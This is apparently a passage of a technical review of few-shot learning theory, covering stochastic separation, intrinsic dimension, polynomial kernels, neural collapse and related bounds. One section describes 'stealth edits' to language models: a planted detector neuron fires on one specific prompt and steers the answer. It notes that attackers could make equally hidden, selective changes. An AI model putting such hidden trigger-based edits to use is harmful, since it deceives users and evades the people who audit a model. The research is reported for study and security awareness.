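In the limit of a very narrow kernel, all mapped points are orthogonal to each other, so the rule recognises only the examples it was trained on. This is the clearest reason to treat the two effects separately, because the narrow kernel would be ideal if only orthogonality mattered.

### A test on handwritten digits

The paper's last experiment uses a neural network as the feature map. Sutton and colleagues used a convolutional network with about 20,000 parameters and MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. This network reaches roughly 99% accuracy when trained on all ten digits. For the experiment, they removed one digit from the training set and trained the network from scratch on the other nine for 700 passes through the data. They used the 50 outputs of the last hidden layer as the features.

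The researchers then gave the rule ten random examples of the missing digit. They used the average of the old training data in feature space as c_old. They shifted the features to put this average at the origin, then scaled them all by the largest length in either training set. The task was to decide whether an unseen test image showed the new digit or one of the nine old ones. They repeated this with 20 different samples of ten examples for each of the ten digits, and then again with polynomial kernels of degree 2 to 5 applied to the network's features, using the same samples for every degree.

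They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve. For each value of θ, the curve plots the share of new digits the rule recognises against the share of old digits it mislabels. The area equals the probability that a random image of the new digit scores higher than a random image of an old one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. The graph of the average areas runs from 0.80 to 1.00, and the areas increased with the kernel's degree, in line with the simulations.

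The rule therefore works with only ten examples on features from a real network that had not been trained on the new digit. But the experiment uses only one easy data set and one network design, and its 20 repeats vary the examples but not the training of the network. It does not compare the rule with other simple methods, such as nearest neighbours or logistic regression on the same features, so it does not establish that the rule is a good choice among them. The area under the curve also does not account for the choice of θ, which a learner with ten examples would have to make before seeing any test images.

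The researchers also did not measure λ, p or s for the network's features, so the reason for the improvement with degree is uncertain. Localisation and orthogonality may both have increased, as the theory suggests, but the form of the rule offers a simpler explanation. Apart from a constant, the score of an image x is the average of (1 + (x, xᵢ))^m over the ten examples minus the same average over the old training images. At degree 1, only the average of the examples matters. At degree 5, an example whose inner product with x is 0.8 counts 3.5 times as much as one at 0.4. A high degree therefore makes the rule more like a comparison with the nearest examples, which would help with a digit that people write in several styles, such as a 7 with or without a bar.

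Five is also a low maximum order for the polynomial maps. Sutton, Qinghua Zhou and colleagues found in a 2023 paper that high-order polynomial maps can make data harder to separate.

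## Intrinsic dimension measured by separability, and other geometric theories

The warning about high-order polynomials comes from a 2023 paper in which Sutton and colleagues replaced the number of dimensions with a direct measure of how easily points separate. They wanted such a measure because high dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for separating two classes. For example, if two classes are uniformly distributed in balls of radius 1, with centres a distance ε apart, the best linear classifier is the plane halfway between the centres. If ε is 2 or more, the plane separates the classes perfectly, even in one dimension. If ε = 0.5, it classifies about 63% of points correctly in one dimension and over 99% in 100 dimensions. But if ε = 0.02, it classifies only 54% correctly in 100 dimensions.

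### A dimension defined by pairs of points

Draw two points x and y independently from the same distribution, choose a centre c, and place a plane through y at right angles to the line from c to y. The plane fails to separate the two points if x lies on it or beyond it. The intrinsic dimension, dim, is the number for which

P((x − y, y − c) ≥ 0) = 2^−(dim+1).

Each extra dimension halves the chance of failure. The "+1" gives a uniform n-dimensional ball an intrinsic dimension of exactly n when c is its centre. If the ball has radius 1 and c is the origin, the points y that fail to separate from a fixed x fill the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the origin to x. This smaller ball has radius ‖x‖/2 and takes up a share (‖x‖/2)^n of the unit ball. The average of ‖x‖^n over the unit ball is ½, so the probability of failure is 2^−(n+1).

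For other distributions, the intrinsic dimension can be far from the number of coordinates. Points on a circle around c have infinite intrinsic dimension, because the tangent at each point separates it from all the others. The intrinsic dimension also depends on the choice of c. A uniform ball in 100 dimensions has intrinsic dimension 100 when c is the ball's centre, but only about 11 when c is at distance 2 from that centre. As c moves very far away, the intrinsic dimension approaches 0, because the planes become almost parallel and x lies beyond the plane through y half the time.

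The relative intrinsic dimension, dim(new, old), uses the same formula with y from the new class and x from the old data. Its minimum is −1, reached when every old point lies beyond every plane. Swapping the classes changes the result. For two unit balls that don't overlap, with c at c_old, dim(new, old) is infinite. In one dimension, however, dim(old, new) is 0 because half of the old points lie between c_old and the new class, and a plane through any of them has the whole new class beyond it.

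### Bounds on learning, and the choice of threshold

The 2023 rule gives z the new label when its average score against the k examples yᵢ,

L(z) = (1/k)Σ(z − yᵢ, yᵢ − c),

is at least θ. Let p_new be the probability that one member of the new class scores at least θ against another, and let p_old be the same probability for an old point scored against a member of the new class. Sutton and colleagues prove that

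p_new^k ≤ P(new class recognised) ≤ 1 − (1 − p_new)^k,

(1 − p_old)^k ≤ P(old answer kept) ≤ 1 − p_old^k.

The proof uses the fact that the average of a point's k scores reaches θ if all of them do, and falls short if all of them do. For a fixed point z, the scores are independent, so all of them reach θ with probability q(z)^k, where q(z) is the probability that the score from one example reaches θ. By Jensen's inequality, the average of q(z)^k over all z is at least the kth power of the average of q(z). This gives the first lower bound, and the other three follow in the same way.

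Take five examples, θ = 0, and a value of 10 for both the new class's own dimension and dim(new, old). Then p_new = p_old = 2^−11, or about 0.0005. The rule keeps old answers with probability at least 0.9975, but it recognises the new class at most 0.244% of the time. (The corollary that restates the theorem in terms of dimension has a misprint in its second line, which gives each bound as one minus its correct value. For this example, its lower bound for the old data would be 0.0024 and its upper bound about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷.)

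The rule does so badly on the new class because L(z) ≥ 0 requires z to lie beyond the average of the examples, on the side away from the old data, by a margin that grows with the examples' spread. In high dimension hardly any member of the class lies that far out, so the threshold must be lowered. For uniform unit balls in 100 dimensions with centres 2 apart and c = c_old, members of the new class typically score about −1 and old points about −5. With θ = −3 and five examples, both lower bounds exceed 0.9999.

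The paper describes intrinsic dimension as necessary and sufficient for learning. The two-sided bounds support this only for this rule, and only if p_new and p_old refer to the threshold in use. The dimensions at θ = 0 are not enough, because in the two-ball example they predict failure for a problem that a different threshold solves almost perfectly. The bounds are also informative only when the pair probabilities are close to 0 or 1. With p_new = ½ and five examples, they place the chance of recognition between 3% and 97%.

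### Why separability peaks at some polynomial degree

The same paper calculates the intrinsic dimension of data distributed uniformly in a unit ball after a polynomial map with kernel (b² + (x, y))^m, where b > 1. The number of features grows quickly with the degree m. Ten coordinates become 66 features at degree 2 and 3,003 at degree 5. The intrinsic dimension, however, peaks at some degree and then declines.

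The centre is responsible for both the rise and the fall. If c were the origin of feature space, x would lie beyond the plane through y exactly when κ(x, y) ≥ κ(y, y). For this kernel that means (x, y) ≥ (y, y), whatever the degree, so the dimension would stay at n. With c at the average, the condition becomes

κ(x, y) − κ(y, y) ≥ q(x) − q(y), where q(x) = (φ(x), c).

For degrees above 1, q grows with the length of x. Any x that met the old condition is at least as long as y, so at moderate degrees the new condition is harder to meet and separation improves. At very high degrees, points near the surface of the ball dominate c, and the q terms outweigh the kernel values. The plane then fails whenever x is shorter than y, which happens half the time, so the intrinsic dimension falls towards 0.

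In November 2022, Sutton and colleagues had found that raising the degree improved both orthogonality and localisation. The two findings are compatible because they concern different quantities. In feature space, the plane through y fails when

cos(angle between x and y, seen from c) · ‖x − c‖ ≥ ‖y − c‖.

The 2022 paper looked at angles between normalised pairs and at volumes relative to the most distant mapped point, and its simulations stopped at degree 5. The 2023 measure also depends on how much the distances from c vary within a class. If the cosine is 0.1, the plane fails only when x is at least ten times as far from c as y, but a high-degree map can stretch distances that much. Neither calculation involves a second class, so the degree at the peak need not be the best for telling two classes apart.

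### Measurements in language models

The distribution of real features is rarely known, but anyone with enough samples can estimate their intrinsic dimension by counting pairs. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, did this for three language models, Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B. They wanted to correct a single wrong answer without retraining, by building a corrector into the model's own weights. Their method records the model's features at the end of the prompt that caused the error and adds a detector neuron that responds to features very close to them. When the neuron responds, it activates a vector that leads the model to the corrected answer.

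The edit must not affect other prompts. Because the models normalise their features, the points lie on a sphere or a stretched sphere, where the original definition would give an infinite dimension. The 2024 paper therefore replaces the zero in the definition with a threshold, about −0.02 for the detector in its experiments. A low dimension then means two random prompts often have nearly the same features.

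This determines how selective an edit can be. Suppose a random prompt activates the detector with probability a. Two independent prompts both activate it with probability a², and in that case both are close to the recorded features and therefore to each other. So a² is at most 2^−(dim+1), and

a ≤ 2^−(dim+1)/2.

With dimension 20, an unrelated prompt would activate the detector at most once in about 1,450 tries.

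Sutton and colleagues estimated the dimension from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts. It was typically far below the number of features and highest about halfway through the model. The prompts form about 200 million pairs, so this kind of count cannot measure dimensions much above 26. The researchers then made 1,000 separate corrections from each of two sets of factual prompts. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt in the same set activated the detectors. The early layers had lower dimension and edits there were less selective, which is consistent with the bound. An attacker could make equally selective changes, so the researchers consider altered models from unknown sources a security risk.

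These edits test only half of the few-shot problem. The detector should respond to one known prompt and nothing else, so high dimension is an advantage. A rule for a new class must also respond to members of that class that were not among the training examples.

### Predicting error from the shape of the classes

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, address that part of the problem. They consider two new classes, a and b, with k examples of each, and assign a test point to the class with the nearer average. They approximate each class by an ellipsoid in feature space. The predicted error on class a is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

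½[S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/k] / [1/(kD_a) + O_b/k + O_a]^(1/2),

if minor terms are left out. The formula uses these quantities:

- R_a and R_b are the radii of the classes, that is, the root-mean-square distances of their points from their centres;
- S is the squared distance between the two centres, divided by R_a²;
- D_a is the number of dimensions along which class a varies appreciably, and equals n if it varies equally in all n directions;
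- O_a and O_b measure how much each class varies along the line between the centres.

Suppose the radii are equal, the overlaps are zero and S = 0.3, so the centres are only about half a radius apart. With five examples, the predicted error is 12% if D_a = 12 and 2.4% if D_a = 35. These values of D_a are roughly the dimensions the researchers measured in macaque visual cortex and in an image-recognition network.

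They trained the network on 1,000 kinds of object and tested it on pairs from 1,000 new kinds. The nearest-average rule was right 98.6% of the time with five examples of each kind and 92.0% with one; guessing would give 50%. An untrained network reached only about 56% with five examples. Recordings from 168 neurons in macaques gave 84% on a different set of 64 synthetic objects. For both the trained network and the neurons, the formula predicted well which pairs would be difficult.

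This account agrees with Tyukin and colleagues that high dimension helps, since quasi-orthogonality makes the term 1/(kD_a) small. But the formula predicts the typical error, whereas their theorems give guarantees. It also includes the benefit of additional examples, which the March 2022 formula did not. According to the formula, some error remains however many examples there are, because O_a does not shrink with k. When examples are few and the radii are unequal, the nearest-average rule favours the narrower class and misclassifies members of the wider class more often. With one example of each, the network recognised prairie gentians 87% of the time against plumbagos, but plumbagos only 44% of the time. The threshold θ in Tyukin and colleagues' rules could correct such a bias if the radii were known.

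The layer with the highest dimension is not necessarily the best one for few-shot learning. Sorscher and colleagues found that dimension rose in a network's early layers and fell in the late ones, while the error kept decreasing because the class centres moved further apart.

### How pretraining could produce suitable classes

All these theories start from a given feature map. Galanti, György and Hutter (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers*, ask why ordinary training should produce features that suit classes the network has never seen. Their explanation relies on neural collapse, which Papyan and co-workers described in 2020. As training continues, the features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the class averages spread out to equal distances from one another. The measure of tightness is

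V = (variance of a class) / (squared distance between its centre and another class's centre),

which is the reciprocal of S in the formula above.

The main assumption is that the old and new classes are independent draws from one population of classes. If the network makes many old classes compact, it will then probably do the same for new ones. Suppose the network trains on N classes with M examples of each. For two new classes with k examples each, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the average error has the form

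V_old + G(k²/√M + 1/√N).

V_old is the average of V over the training classes, and G depends on the network's weights and on the smallest distance between class centres. The k² makes the guarantee weaker as examples are added, as in the March 2022 theorem. Galanti and colleagues attribute this to their method of proof.

They also acknowledge that the bound is loose. With five examples, its constant multiplies V_old by about 218, and the last term alone stays above 1 until N exceeds 50 million, even for the most favourable G. Their experiments used at most 64 training classes. After the paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, Galanti (2026) explained it in an article, *Why Pretrained Classifiers Work So Well in Few-Shot Learning*. Galanti presents the bound as a conceptual result, not a forecast of accuracy, and adds that the theorem gives no reason to expect success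 on new classes from a different population.

The experiments support the proposed mechanism. Training on more classes made new classes more compact and improved few-shot accuracy. But on most data sets V stayed above 1 for the new classes, so their spread was larger than the distance between their centres. Compactness alone does not explain why the networks still learned these classes reasonably well. The formula of Sorscher and colleagues allows for this, because high dimension can keep the error low even when S = 0.3, which corresponds to V = 3.3.

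Neural collapse provides the localisation that Tyukin, Sutton and Gorban's theorems need, but it also shows that a higher intrinsic dimension is not always better. If every member of a class had the same features, the class would have dimension −1, the lowest possible value, yet one example would be enough to recognise it. A high dim(new, old) helps preserve old answers, but the new class itself need not have a high dimension.

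### A separation theorem for two classes

Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, objects that stochastic separation theorems cannot be applied directly to two real classes, such as cats and dogs, because they are about separating one point from the rest of its own data set. This criticism is fair for the original theorems, but it does not apply to those of 2021 and 2022, which treat the new class and the old data as separate distributions. Zhang does not discuss these later theorems.

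Zhang assumes that the two classes have different means and that each class has independent coordinates whose variances sum to less than a fixed limit, however large the dimension n. The variance of a class along a random direction is then on average at most the limit divided by n, so its projection falls in a narrow band around the projected mean. Zhang concludes that, in high enough dimension, the two classes separate along any direction on which their means project to different points.

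That conclusion is too broad. The proof fixes the gap between the projected means and then lets n grow, but along a random direction the gap shrinks at the same rate as the bands. If two spherical normal distributions each have total variance 1 and their means are at distance 1, a pair of points, one from each class, projects onto a random direction in the right order about 70% of the time, however large n is. Along the line between the means, the order is almost always right at n = 100.

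Zhang notes that random directions are nearly perpendicular to the difference between the means, and recommends adding some randomness to the line between the means instead. Even this line fails if most of a class's variance lies along it, which is the overlap O_a in the formula of Sorscher and colleagues. The theorem also uses the true means, so it does not cover how many examples a learner needs to find the direction.

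Tyukin, Sutton and Gorban advise training networks to minimise the intrinsic dimension of each class, which appears to be the opposite of what Sorscher and colleagues recommend. But the proof limits a class's total variance, which measures its size rather than its dimension. A class with variance 1/n in each of n coordinates meets this assumption, yet it varies equally in all n directions. Under both theories, a larger n makes such a class easier to separate.
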